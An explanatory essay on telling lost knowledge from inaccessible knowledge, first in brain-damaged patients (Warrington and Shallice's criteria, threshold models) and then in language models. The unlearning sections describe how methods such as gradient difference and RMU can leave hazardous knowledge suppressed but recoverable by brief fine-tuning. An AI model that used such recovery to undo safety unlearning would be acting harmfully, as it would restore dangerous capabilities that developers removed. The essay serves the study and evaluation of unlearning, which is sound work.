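# Access and storage deficits: how to tell lost knowledge from knowledge that cannot be retrieved

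## What it means to say that knowledge is lost or only out of reach

An access deficit is a failure to reach or use knowledge that a person or machine still stores, while in a storage deficit the knowledge itself is damaged or gone. The distinction comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes thinking and behaviour, where Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed behavioural signs for telling the two apart in individual patients. Researchers now apply the same distinction to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers want to delete some knowledge from these models, such as how to make a biological weapon, and they need to find out whether a model that no longer gives the answer has actually lost it.

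### One wrong answer, five possible faults

In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who saw a picture of an elephant at four test sessions over a year and a half. The patient called it "elephant", "horse", "horse" and finally "animal".

A patient shown a picture of an elephant could answer "horse" for several reasons. The input may have failed, meaning the patient did not see the picture clearly. The route may have failed, where a route is the path by which a question reaches stored knowledge, such as print, speech, pictures or a particular language. The patient then sees the picture clearly, but seeing it no longer brings to mind what they know about elephants, while hearing the word still would. The stored knowledge may have decayed, so that it no longer distinguishes an elephant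 from a horse. Selection may have failed, meaning knowledge of both animals comes to mind and the patient cannot hold back the wrong one. Or the response may have failed, meaning the patient knows what the animal is but cannot find the word.

*The semantic storage loss score*, a paper on measuring how much knowledge a patient has lost, sorts picture-naming failures in much the same way. Once a clinician has ruled out vision problems, many people with Broca's aphasia (halting, effortful speech after a stroke) turn out to have intact concepts and to have trouble only with the sound of the word. Other patients have a problem with the concepts themselves or with the control of them.

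A single wrong answer fits all five faults, so separating them means changing one part of the test and keeping the rest. Anand and colleagues reversed the naming test by asking 19 patients with semantic dementia, the disease of the patient above, to draw animals from their spoken names. The drawings lost detail much as the names patients give do, and within a year of the first drawing one patient's duck had four legs. Neither poor eyesight nor trouble finding words can explain a decline that appears in both naming and drawing. A fault of selection is harder to exclude, since it could also lead a patient to draw the legs of a competing animal.

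A language model can fail a question in comparable ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact. But a model can also fail this question and still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, a pattern researchers call the reversal curse. Other failures happen at the start of the response. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 models made on English questions with longer answers. Random or wrong openings did not help. A correct opening also narrows the choice of answers, so some of those corrections could be guesses.

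### Semantic memory and three diagnoses

The knowledge that these patients have lost or cannot retrieve is mostly semantic memory. The term comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving. According to *Volumetric analysis of hippocampal subregions and subfields*, his definition covers knowledge of concepts, facts, objects and words that is not tied to a particular time or place. It includes knowing what an elephant is, but not remembering a day at the zoo, which is part of episodic memory, the memory of events. Cole, Clark and Poole (2024), in *Semantic dementia*, also include learned social and moral rules, so the loss of semantic memory can affect much more than vocabulary.

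Aphasia is a language disorder that follows damage to the brain's language areas, which are on the left side for most people. According to *Aphasia*, a guide from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), stroke is the leading cause, and the disorder affects speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Aphasia alone does not show whether semantic memory is damaged. A person may be unable to produce the word "elephant" and still know as much about elephants as anyone else.

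Semantic dementia is a degenerative disease of the anterior temporal lobes, near the front of the brain's lower sides, that gradually erodes knowledge of words and things. Speech stays fluent and grammatical, but Anand and colleagues note that a patient asked by a doctor about comprehension may reply, "What's comprehension?" Rare and specific knowledge is lost before common and general knowledge. Cole and colleagues describe a woman of 69 who could identify a penguin only as a "bird", and who could not name a kangaroo but said that it jumps. Giving the first letter of a missing word can help a person with Alzheimer's disease find it, but does little for a person with semantic dementia.

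Semantic aphasia is an impaired use of meaning, in both words and pictures, after a left-hemisphere stroke. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, attribute it to damage to semantic control, the processes that select the knowledge a task needs and suppress competing knowledge. These patients do much better with a helpful cue and worse with a misleading one. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*: the patients match salt with pepper fairly well but have more trouble matching salt with sugar, where the link is weaker and they have to look for it.

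Semantic dementia is usually interpreted as a storage deficit and semantic aphasia as an access deficit. This interpretation is an inference from behaviour, and not everyone accepts such a neat division. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* argues that semantic dementia impairs access as well as storage. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a review, acknowledges that no single theory explains everything stroke patients do, although the leading theories agree that their knowledge is intact. Thompson and colleagues point out that "access" also covers two different problems. In one, a particular kind of input no longer leads to meaning, as when a person hears speech but cannot understand it. In the other, every kind of input gets through, but the patient cannot control what comes to mind. Switching from speech to pictures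 should help with the first problem but do little for the second.

### Knowledge in the weights of a language model

A language model is a very large calculation. It turns a text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer's calculation depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. One of the smaller models that researchers commonly study has eight billion of them. Training runs the calculation on a passage, compares the prediction with the real next token, and adjusts the weights to make the real one slightly more probable. After enough passages about Oasis, the weights make "Oasis" a likely continuation of certain questions.

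The fact about the Boardwalk club is spread over weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer cannot look it up in a list of facts inside the model. Saying that a model stores a fact is therefore a claim about what its weights make possible, and the evidence has to come from running the model, inspecting the numbers inside it or training it further.

Three ways of changing a trained model matter for what follows.

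- Ablation deletes or silences chosen parts of the network, for instance by setting them to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. It is the nearest thing to a brain lesion.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The nudging is the same as before and usually much briefer. It can teach new facts, and it can also change which of the old ones show in the answers.
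- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from the start. The data or facts that it should remove are the forget set; those that it should leave intact are the retain set.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three unlearning methods. The simplest to state is gradient difference. A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicts a text, and ordinary training lowers it. Gradient difference lowers this quantity instead:

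−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

One unlearning method trains the model on a loss with two terms. The first has a minus sign, which makes the model worse on the forget set, the second keeps it good on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. Another method, RMU, scrambles the activity in some of the model's layers when a prompt touches on the forbidden subject. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

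None of these unlearning procedures measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A model can meet the gradient difference objective by losing the facts, or by keeping them and learning not to produce them. The second outcome, in which the knowledge no longer appears in the output but can still be recovered from the model, is called suppression. The main reason to suspect suppression is that unlearned knowledge often returns after a little fine-tuning.

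### Three meanings of "gone"

People who say that knowledge is gone may mean any of these:

- *No answer.* The person or model gives no correct answer on the tests that anyone has tried.
- *No trace.* No method of any kind recovers the knowledge.
- *No head start.* Relearning the knowledge takes as much effort as it takes a comparable learner that never had it.

The claim that there is "no answer" is the easiest to establish but the weakest, because it depends on which tests are used. Repeating a test many times does not solve this problem. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a model that failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every incorrect candidate.

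"No trace" is far stronger, and Deeb and Roger give it an exact form. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, and train and then unlearn a model there. If unlearning has fully removed the fact, the weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

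I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. At zero, nobody could do better than guess, whatever the method. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge. It is also hard to verify, since the failure of ten methods of recovery leaves open what an eleventh would find.

Deeb and Roger also built a model in which "no answer" very nearly holds while the other two meanings fail. They invented people and assigned them random birth years, so that knowing one birth year would not help predict another. They fine-tuned a model on these facts with the second half of its layers frozen, so all the learning had to happen in the first half. The model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy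 on the retain set, made up of other birthdays, was 82%.

The first half of the layers, where the birthdays had been added, had not changed at all, though the 35% accuracy alone might suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger then fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set and tested it on held-out facts from the same set. Because these facts were not in the recovery training, their return could not be new learning. Accuracy on them rose to 83%. A never-trained control, a comparable model that had never seen any of the birthdays, reached at most 31.2% after this kind of training.

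A fairly ordinary method recovered the knowledge, so a trace of it had remained. We can also infer a head start, because a model that already gets 83% of the held-out birthdays right has much less left to learn than one at 31.2%, although the experiment did not time how long relearning them would take. The 35% score only roughly counts as "no answer", since blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The case is also artificial. It proves that knowledge can be lost in one sense but not in another, but Deeb and Roger doubt how far the result applies to knowledge that a model hides in less contrived ways.

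### Measuring a head start

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how to measure a head start in 1885, using lists of nonsense syllables. His measure is savings, the share of training effort spared in relearning, compared with a learner that never had the knowledge:

savings = (effort of a naive learner − effort of the relearner) ÷ effort of a naive learner

Savings are the fraction of learning effort that earlier practice removes, with effort measured in seconds, repetitions or training steps. Savings of 0 mean no head start, and savings of 1 mean that there was nothing to relearn. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) reprints figures from Ebbinghaus that illustrate the calculation. A set of lists took 1,270 seconds to learn with no earlier practice, while comparable lists that had received 64 repetitions the day before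 took 454 seconds. Savings are therefore (1,270 − 454) ÷ 1,270, or about 0.64. With only eight repetitions the day before, learning took 1,167 seconds and savings were about 0.08, a head start that an ordinary recall test might easily miss.

In his standard experiments, Ebbinghaus used the learner's own first learning as the naive baseline. Murre and Chessa show why this works well if memory strength grows in proportion to study time. Suppose that learning a list takes time L, and that after a delay a fraction f of the resulting strength remains. Relearning has to supply only the missing part, which takes L − fL. The savings formula then gives exactly f, however strong the memory was to begin with. The assumption fits Ebbinghaus's own data closely. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained a similar forgetting curve, again from a single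 person learning lists. A neural network may not gain strength at such a steady rate during fine-tuning, so savings of 0.6 in a language model do not show that 60% of the knowledge survived.

Outside Ebbinghaus's study, the harder problem is the baseline, because nobody timed how long a patient took to learn the word "elephant" as a child. *The Dynamic Interplay between Loss of Semantic Memory and Semantic Learning Capacity* (Luzzi, Baldinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports from earlier work that patients with semantic dementia can relearn some forgotten words through frequent practice, though the gain fades quickly once they stop. Relearning alone is no evidence of a surviving trace, since people also learn entirely new words through practice. A healthy beginner wouldn't be a fair comparison either. Luzzi and colleagues taught 12 patients and 6 healthy people invented names for 20 abstract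 figures, which neither group could have known before, and the patients could name fewer of them afterwards. A patient may therefore relearn old words slowly because they learn any word slowly.

Tests on language models often lack a baseline too. Deeb and Roger object that researchers cannot tell whether knowledge was hidden or removed by counting the fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover its accuracy, because they have no reliable figure to compare the count with. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which would reduce the savings in relearning without removing the knowledge. But researchers can at least train a comparison model that never learned the material, which clinicians cannot do for a patient.

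## Single patients: the criteria of Warrington and Shallice

In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described patients with the disease now called semantic dementia. According to *Semantic processing in aphasia* (Dyson, Morgan and Herbert, 2020), early in the illness the patients confused members of the same category, as in calling a zebra a horse. Later they gave only the category name, "animal".

The patients' knowledge declined gradually but was consistent from one test to the next. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, looked back on such patients and described their understanding as stable but impoverished. The patients could identify a limited set of items and knew at most the category of everything else. The loss could be severe without severe amnesia, so it was not simply part of a general memory failure.

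Consistent failure on the same items suggests a storage deficit. A patient who still knew about zebras but could only sometimes retrieve that knowledge should answer correctly about them on some occasions. If the patient fails every time, there is no behavioural evidence that the knowledge is still there.

### A.R. and semantic access dyslexia

In 1979 Warrington and Tim Shallice reported a patient, A.R., whose pattern of failures looked different. A.R. had an acquired dyslexia, a reading impairment caused by brain damage in someone who used to read normally. The written words A.R. failed on changed from one session to the next, and cues helped. Warrington and Shallice concluded that A.R. still had the knowledge but could not reliably reach it from print. They named the disorder "semantic access dyslexia". *Novel matched stimuli for assessment of lexical semantics* (2021) places A.R.'s impairment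 in the link between meaning and the lexicon, the mind's store of word forms.

A patient's answers can vary because of tiredness or inattention rather than an access deficit, and a cue can help a patient guess a word they do not understand. The case for an access deficit is stronger when variable answers and improvement with cues appear together, because unreliable access to stored knowledge would produce both.

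The 1979 paper also described some signs of the opposite condition, a damaged store: the patient fails on the same items each time, has more trouble with details than with categories, and has more trouble with rare words than with common ones. In 1987 and 1988 Shallice set out five criteria for telling the two deficits apart.

| Criterion | Test | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
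| Item consistency | Give the same items twice | The same items fail | Failures move between items |
| Word frequency | Compare common and rare words | Rare words do much worse | Little difference |
| Category knowledge | Ask for the category, then for details | The category outlasts the details | The category has no special advantage |
| Cues and priming | Give a hint or a related word | Little benefit | Clear benefit |
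| Presentation rate | Vary the pause before the next trial | No effect | A longer pause helps |

### Two patients with damage to both temporal lobes

The 1984 paper gives full figures for three of these tests. It reports four people who had survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. Two of them spoke well enough to describe pictures and define words: J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, and S.B.Y., a 48-year-old naval engineer. Both were severely amnesic but scored in the average range on intelligence tests.

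The criteria concern the meaning of an item, so the tester must first rule out faults in seeing, hearing and speaking. J.B.R. made no errors in matching 20 photographs of objects from ordinary and unusual angles. In one experiment both patients had to repeat each word correctly before defining it, which rules out mishearing. J.B.R. also mimed how to use real objects and foods, and did so appropriately for 65% of the objects but only 20% of the foods. A person whose only problem was finding words should have done about equally well with both.

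Warrington and Shallice scored the spoken answers generously. Three judges accepted any reasonable evidence that the patient had grasped the core of the concept, but gave no credit for naming only the category. Even so, J.B.R. identified only 6% of pictures of animals and plants, compared with 90% of pictures of inanimate objects. J.B.R. described a compass as a tool "for telling direction you are going" but answered "don't know" for a parrot.

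### Item consistency

The tester gives the same items on two occasions and counts how many the patient gets right both times. If the patient has lost knowledge of certain items, they should get those items wrong both times. If access is unreliable, they may get an item wrong the first time and right the second.

Some overlap will happen by chance, and the count means nothing until the tester has worked out how much. Suppose a patient sees 100 items twice and gets 60 right each time. If success on one occasion is unrelated to success on the other, the expected number right twice is 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The expected number wrong twice is 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16, and the other 48 items should change. A consistent patient with the same two scores might produce the right-hand column:

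| Result over two tests | Expected by chance | Consistent patient |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 36 | 56 |
| Right once | 48 | 8 |
| Wrong twice | 16 | 36 |

Both patients score 60% at each session, so the totals alone cannot distinguish them. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the observed counts lie from the expected ones. For each cell, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The 48 changing items form two cells here, 24 that go from right to wrong and 24 that go from wrong to right, and the consistent patient has 4 in each. So

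χ² = 20²/36 + 20²/24 + 20²/24 + 20²/16 ≈ 69.4

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Because χ² grows with the number of items, Warrington and Shallice reported the contingency coefficient instead:

C = √(χ² ÷ (N + χ²))

where N is the number of items. C is 0 when the two sessions are unrelated and at most 0.71 in a table of this size. The consistent patient above has a C of 0.64.

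J.B.R. and S.B.Y. took this test with 40 line drawings, mostly of objects. J.B.R. saw the drawings again later the same day. S.B.Y. repeated the task more than a week later, with both the drawings and their spoken names. Warrington and Shallice reported percentages and values of C, and only one set of item counts fits each pair of figures. The table gives these reconstructed counts, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

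| Result over two tests | J.B.R., pictures | S.B.Y., pictures | S.B.Y., spoken names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 25 (18.2) | 15 (9.5) | 15 (11.6) |
| Right once | 4 (17.6) | 9 (20.0) | 13 (19.9) |
| Wrong twice | 11 (4.2) | 16 (10.5) | 12 (8.6) |
| C | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

All three results were above chance, and Warrington and Shallice took them as evidence of a "static impoverished knowledge base". That description suits J.B.R., whose responses changed on only four drawings. It suits S.B.Y. less well, because he defined 13 of the 40 spoken names acceptably on one occasion but not on the other, and lost knowledge is unlikely to explain those failures. "Consistent" in this literature means more consistent than chance, so a patient's responses can be called consistent even if many of them change.

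Unequal difficulty can also produce consistency without any lost items. A patient with purely unreliable access might have a 90% chance of success on each of 50 easy items and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones, with every attempt independent of the last. The patient would average 60 right per session. If all the items were equally difficult, 36 would be expected to be right twice and 16 wrong twice, but here the expected numbers are 45 and 25. C comes to 0.35, slightly more than S.B.Y.'s value for spoken names. Within the easy items, and within the hard ones, the expected overlap is no greater than chance, so a tester who suspects this effect can repeat the calculation separately for groups of items of similar difficulty.

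The test also needs a patient who fails a moderate number of items. If someone gets 95 of 100 right each time, about 90 would be right both times by chance alone, so the result depends on only a few items. Warrington and Shallice calculated C only where both scores were between 20% and 80%. This excluded animals, plants and foods, on which the patients scored too low, and the researchers acknowledged that their argument strictly applied only to inanimate objects. The evidence for a fixed loss therefore comes from the category the patients knew best.

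### Word frequency

To test for an effect of frequency, the examiner compares performance on common and rare words. A storage deficit should spare the common words, because people encounter them more often. The brain therefore probably stores them more strongly, and more of that knowledge survives partial damage. An access deficit should affect common and rare words alike if the fault lies in a process that all words share.

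J.B.R. defined 323 words and S.B.Y. defined 190. The percentages that the judges accepted were:

| Words | J.B.R., concrete | J.B.R., abstract | S.B.Y., concrete | S.B.Y., abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest | 89 | 93 | 76 | 91 |
| Less common | 65 | 71 | 50 | 94 |

Overall, both patients did significantly better with common words. S.B.Y. showed this frequency effect only with concrete words, which he had the most trouble with. He defined "malice" as showing bad will against somebody, but thought that ink was something to put on top of food. In 1975, Warrington had already found a patient who understood concrete words less well than abstract ones.

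Concrete words are normally easier than abstract ones. In a test of matching words to pictures, 45 patients with damage to the left hemisphere averaged 1.6 errors on 30 concrete words and 7.6 on 30 abstract ones. S.B.Y. made 15 errors on the concrete words and 11 on the abstract ones. General difficulty cannot explain this reversal, so it is reasonable to look for frequency effects where S.B.Y.'s knowledge was weakest.

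A frequency effect is weak evidence of a damaged store, because most people with brain damage find rare words harder, and so do healthy people. It is more surprising when a patient does equally badly with common and rare words. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* reports strong effects of frequency and familiarity in semantic dementia and little effect in semantic aphasia. It suggests that common words have many associations, so a person with poor semantic control has more competing knowledge to suppress. If so, frequency may have little effect in these patients because familiarity both helps and hinders them, and the two effects roughly cancel.

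### Category knowledge that outlasts detail

A patient who cannot say what a daffodil is may still know that it is a plant. The examiner tests this by asking for a definition and scoring the category separately from the details that distinguish a daffodil from other plants.

When J.B.R. heard the names of 48 animals and plants, he identified only 8% of them but gave the right category for 90%. S.B.Y. identified none and gave the right category for 75%. On a second list of 40 living things, J.B.R. identified 15% and categorised 50%. When he tried that list again later the same day, he identified 10% and categorised 63%. He categorised far more items than he identified each time, although his apparent category knowledge depended on the list.

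One explanation for the gap is that members of a category share many properties. Almost all animals move, eat and have eyes, so scattered damage can remove several of these facts about a zebra and leave enough to show that it is an animal. Very few facts separate a zebra from a horse, so a patient who no longer knows that zebras have stripes may confuse the two. On Shallice's criteria, an access deficit should not produce this pattern, in which specific knowledge is lost before general knowledge.

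Dyson and colleagues contrast the 1975 patients with J.C.U., a woman with aphasia after a stroke, whom David Howard and Virginia Orchard-Lisle described in 1984. J.C.U. tended to name another member of the same category and seldom gave the category name. A single error of this kind provides little evidence about the type of deficit, since the 1975 patients also made such errors early in their illness. The deficits differ in their course over time, so telling them apart requires tests over months or years.

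Category questions are also easier than questions of detail. There are far fewer categories than animals, and a vague impression that a word names something living is enough to answer correctly. Better performance on category questions would be stronger evidence of lost knowledge if people with other kinds of brain damage found the two kinds of question equally hard. Without that comparison, the pattern could also come from an intact store whose signal is too weak to identify a zebra but strong enough to identify an animal.

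### Cues and priming

When a patient fails to produce a word, the examiner can offer a cue, such as the word's first sounds or a word with a related meaning ("Africa" for someone struggling to read "elephant"). If the patient then succeeds, some of the knowledge must still have been stored. If no cue ever helps, the knowledge may be lost. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* adds that the failure of a cue could equally mean that the person never acquired the knowledge. A hint about ostriches won't help a patient who knew little about birds before falling ill.

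A sound cue mainly helps a patient find the form of a word, while a meaning cue helps test whether the patient can reach the concept. Sound cues help more people name pictures, so a success may show only that the word was on the tip of the patient's tongue.

*The semantic storage loss score* deals with this by combining cues with a second test of the same items. The patient names 64 pictures, eight from each of eight categories. When the patient fails to name one, the examiner gives the first two sounds, such as "os" for "ostrich". The patient also hears the names and picks out the matching pictures, which requires no speech. A patient with a storage deficit for an item should fail at naming it, naming it with a cue, and matching it. Someone who cannot name the ostrich but points to it correctly is more likely to have lost access to the word than knowledge of the bird.

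The right cue helped J.C.U. name pictures, but a wrong cue made naming worse. If a patient names a picture of a tiger correctly when given the sound "t" but calls it a lion when given "l", the patient can clearly produce the right name but has trouble choosing between competitors. Wrong cues also help check for guessing, because a patient who knows nothing about tigers could be led by either sound.

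In a priming test, the patient sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a real word, which requires no answer about meaning. Healthy people accept "apple" faster after seeing "pear" than after seeing "guitar", because the first fruit partly activates knowledge of the second. Patients who do badly when asked directly about meaning can still show this benefit. Dyson and colleagues found normal or unusually strong priming in most of the 20 people with aphasia they tested, whatever their scores on standard tests of meaning.

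If a patient responds faster to "apple" after reading "pear", this priming is good evidence that some link between the two fruits survives and that reading "pear" can activate it. It is poor evidence of how much else survives, because the features the fruits share may be enough to produce the priming even if the patient has lost what distinguishes them.

### Longer pauses and refractoriness

Shallice's last criterion grew out of word-picture matching, a task in which the patient hears a word and points to one of several pictures. The 1984 version used five pictures from one category. Each picture was the correct answer four times over 20 trials, with about two seconds between trials. Guessing would give 20%. K.B., a patient who could name only one of 15 common objects, scored 45% with animals, 55% with foods and 85% with inanimate objects.

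In studies published in 1983 and 1987, Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy varied the pause between trials in tasks of this kind. Their patients, who had severe aphasia, matched words to pictures more accurately when the pause was longer. The pictures and words were the same, and the extra time came before the new word, so the patients needed it to recover from the previous trial, not to think about their answer.

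Warrington and McCarthy's findings led to the idea of refractoriness, a temporary drop in the ability to respond to an item just after that item or a related one has been processed. The term comes from physiology, where a nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again until a short refractory period has passed. Similarly, a damaged semantic system might need an unusually long time after one response before it can respond again.

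Of the five criteria, the effect of presentation rate gives the most direct evidence that a failure is temporary. A few seconds' wait does not restore lost knowledge, so if accuracy rises reliably with a longer pause, the patient must still have had the knowledge behind at least some of the failures at the faster rate. This inference applies only to the items that improve. If the patient fails an item at every rate, the knowledge may be lost, or the patient may need a different kind of help to retrieve it.

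Later experimenters made the effect stronger by testing a small set of related items in repeated cycles. A patient points to the lion, then has to find the tiger with the lion still on the page, and a few trials later has to choose the lion again. Repetition usually improves performance, but Thompson and colleagues report from earlier studies that patients with this type of access deficit get worse over the cycles. Accuracy can also fall across a session even when the related items never repeat.

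That last result complicates the comparison with a nerve cell. If the tiger's representation were the only one that needed to recover, a new animal should be no harder than the first. Thompson and colleagues describe an alternative in which competition builds up between related concepts. The lion may remain active after the patient has chosen it, or the patient may have to suppress it and then have trouble choosing it again. A longer pause would help on either account, because it gives the representation time to recover and the competitor time to fade. The pause experiment can therefore show that the knowledge survived, but not what blocked it.

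It also does not show how common refractoriness is. Thompson and colleagues note that most early research was on single patients or small groups selected because their performance declined over the cycles.

V.E.R., the 1983 patient, understood the names of foods, animals and plants better than the names of inanimate objects, the reverse of J.B.R.'s pattern. Warrington and McCarthy treated V.E.R.'s disorder as an access deficit, while Warrington and Shallice treated J.B.R.'s as damage to the store. A striking impairment in one category can therefore accompany either diagnosis, so J.B.R.'s near-total failure with living things does not prove that the knowledge was gone.

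### When a patient shows only some of the signs

The diagnosis of J.B.R. and S.B.Y. relied on three signs: consistency, frequency effects and the survival of category knowledge. The effects of cues and longer pauses were not part of the argument. According to Shallice's list, both should have made little difference, but this prediction assumes that the five signs occur together.

One reliable success after a cue or a longer pause shows that a patient still had some knowledge of an item. Repeated failure only makes loss more likely, because it is hard to verify that no trace remains. A tester can therefore demonstrate an access deficit for particular items, but can only infer a storage deficit as the best explanation after other kinds of help have failed.

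A patient who fails the same items every time but improves with cues is harder to classify. The patient might have a partly damaged store, or an access deficit that affects some items more than others. Counting the signs of each deficit would not show which one the patient has. Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, treated the distinction itself as a question of theory.

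## Why the criteria may not identify the kind of damage

Shallice's criteria are attractive partly because a tester can apply them without first settling how the brain stores meaning. The brain might store the meaning of "elephant" as one entry in a mental dictionary, a bundle of features or a pattern of activity across many brain cells. In each case, it seems, a patient should fail every time on lost knowledge but only some of the time on blocked knowledge. Rapp and Caramazza argued that the criteria are not "supra-theoretical", meaning that whether they hold depends on which theory of storage is right.

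### The argument from theory

Testers infer a storage deficit from item consistency because they expect a patient with a damaged store to fail the same items each time. That prediction follows if damage erases some items completely and spares the rest. If damage instead weakens every item a little, a patient may get an item right in one test and wrong in the next, even though the store is damaged.

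The prediction that a patient with an access deficit will fail on different words each time also depends on an assumption. It follows if all words share one unreliable path to their meanings. But if each word has its own link to its meaning and the damage cuts some of those links, the patient will fail on the same words every time. Two testers could therefore agree about every answer a patient gave and still reach opposite diagnoses, because they hold different views of what a store is and what a lesion does to it. Anyone who classifies a patient by consistency has assumed one of those views, perhaps without noticing. Rapp and Caramazza concluded that all performance criteria for classifying patients depend on theory in this way, and they used the access and storage criteria as their example.

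Rapp and Caramazza also thought the reported findings were "far from compelling". The original cases give some grounds for doubt. S.B.Y. was thought to have a damaged store but gave inconsistent answers, and A.R. was diagnosed before anyone had added presentation rate to the list of criteria. Rapp and Caramazza still considered the distinction potentially exciting and useful, but they objected to using it before anyone had said what it meant within a particular theory.

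Hagoort (1997) similarly complained that a theory of semantic impairment should ideally start from an explicit account of how healthy people represent word meanings, but that the nature of those representations had played no major part in research on degraded knowledge and failed access.

### A threshold model

A small model makes the problem concrete. Each item has a stored strength, s. A question reaches the item through a link, which passes on a share g of that strength: all of it when g is 1 and none when g is 0. Each attempt also adds some random noise, ε. The patient answers correctly when the total exceeds a threshold, θ:

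g·s + ε > θ

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(g·s − 3), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Before any damage, all 100 items have a strength of 6 and an intact link, so the chance is Φ(3), or 99.9%.

Suppose a disease lowers every item's strength from 6 to 3.25. Each item now has a Φ(0.25), or 60%, chance of success. The noise is new on every attempt, so success in one session does not predict success in the next, and the contingency coefficient C is 0. The consistency test would suggest an access deficit, although only the store is damaged.

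If the damage instead cuts the links to 40 items and leaves the store intact, the patient fails those 40 at the first session and, apart from a rare slip, the same 40 at the second. The contingency coefficient, C, is then close to its maximum of 0.71. This result would point to a storage deficit, although the store still holds all 100 items at full strength.

The two patients look very different, and each has the opposite fault from the one the criterion indicates. Some faults are even harder to tell apart. If every link passes on only 54% of an intact strength of 6, the signal is again about 3.25 and every item has a 60% chance of being answered correctly. Accuracy in this model depends only on the product of g and s, so even repeating the test a thousand times would not show which of the two had fallen.

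Whether the model is right to distinguish an item with no working link from a lost item depends on the theory of how knowledge is stored. A library book still exists when its catalogue card goes missing, but in a network whose knowledge consists of its connections, cutting a connection can both block a signal and destroy knowledge. Rogers and colleagues trace the sharp line between storage and retrieval to the digital computers that inspired cognitive psychology when the criteria were new. They argue that network theories blur this line, which makes it harder to know what a "storage" or "retrieval" deficit refers to. They still distinguish the death of cells in the anterior temporal lobes, which permanently destroys knowledge, from damage to semantic control, which leaves the knowledge in place but makes it hard to use.

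### The other four criteria in the same model

To test the remaining criteria, we give the model 50 common words with a starting strength of 6 and 50 rare words with a starting strength of 5. A cue adds 1 to the signal. A question about an item's category is easier than one about its details, so its threshold is 2 instead of 3, which changes accuracy exactly as the cue does. A fast pace subtracts 1 from the signal because the patient has not fully recovered from the previous trial. Healthy people also show mild effects of this sort, naming pictures more slowly when related pictures keep coming up. The sizes of these effects are invented, and only the pattern of results matters.

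The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers after several kinds of damage, and the value of C over two sessions at the normal pace.

| Damage | Common words | Rare words | All words | All, with a cue or for category | All, fast pace | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 91 | – |
| Every strength falls by 2.2 (storage) | 79 | 42 | 60 | 88 | 27 | 0.14 |
| Threshold rises by 2.2 (access) | 79 | 42 | 60 | 88 | 27 | 0.14 |
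| 40% of items erased (storage) | 60 | 59 | 59 | 61 | 55 | 0.70 |
| Links to 40% of items cut (access) | 60 | 59 | 59 | 61 | 55 | 0.70 |
| Every link fails on 40% of trials (access) | 60 | 59 | 59 | 61 | 55 | 0.00 |

None of the rows matches Shallice's description of a storage deficit, which combines consistent failure, a strong frequency effect, an advantage for category questions, and little benefit from cues or pauses. When items are weakened, the patient shows the frequency effect and the category advantage, but is inconsistent and improves a good deal with a cue. When items are erased, the patient fails consistently and cues and pauses barely help, but the patient does no better on common words than on rare ones and loses category knowledge along with the details.

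The pattern he described for an access deficit does not appear either. When links fail at random, responses are inconsistent and frequency has almost no effect, but a cue adds only two points.

More specific assumptions can make both descriptions work. If the disease erases 20% of the common words and 60% of the rare ones, accuracy is 80% and 39%, and the patient still fails on the same words each time. Category knowledge can survive if the brain stores it separately from the details, or stores it in many places. If the damage is to access, links might fail because they have not recovered from the last trial, so a pause would help, and a cue might provide a second route to the item. These assumptions are all reasonable, but each is a theoretical claim about storage or damage, and Shallice's list does not follow without them.

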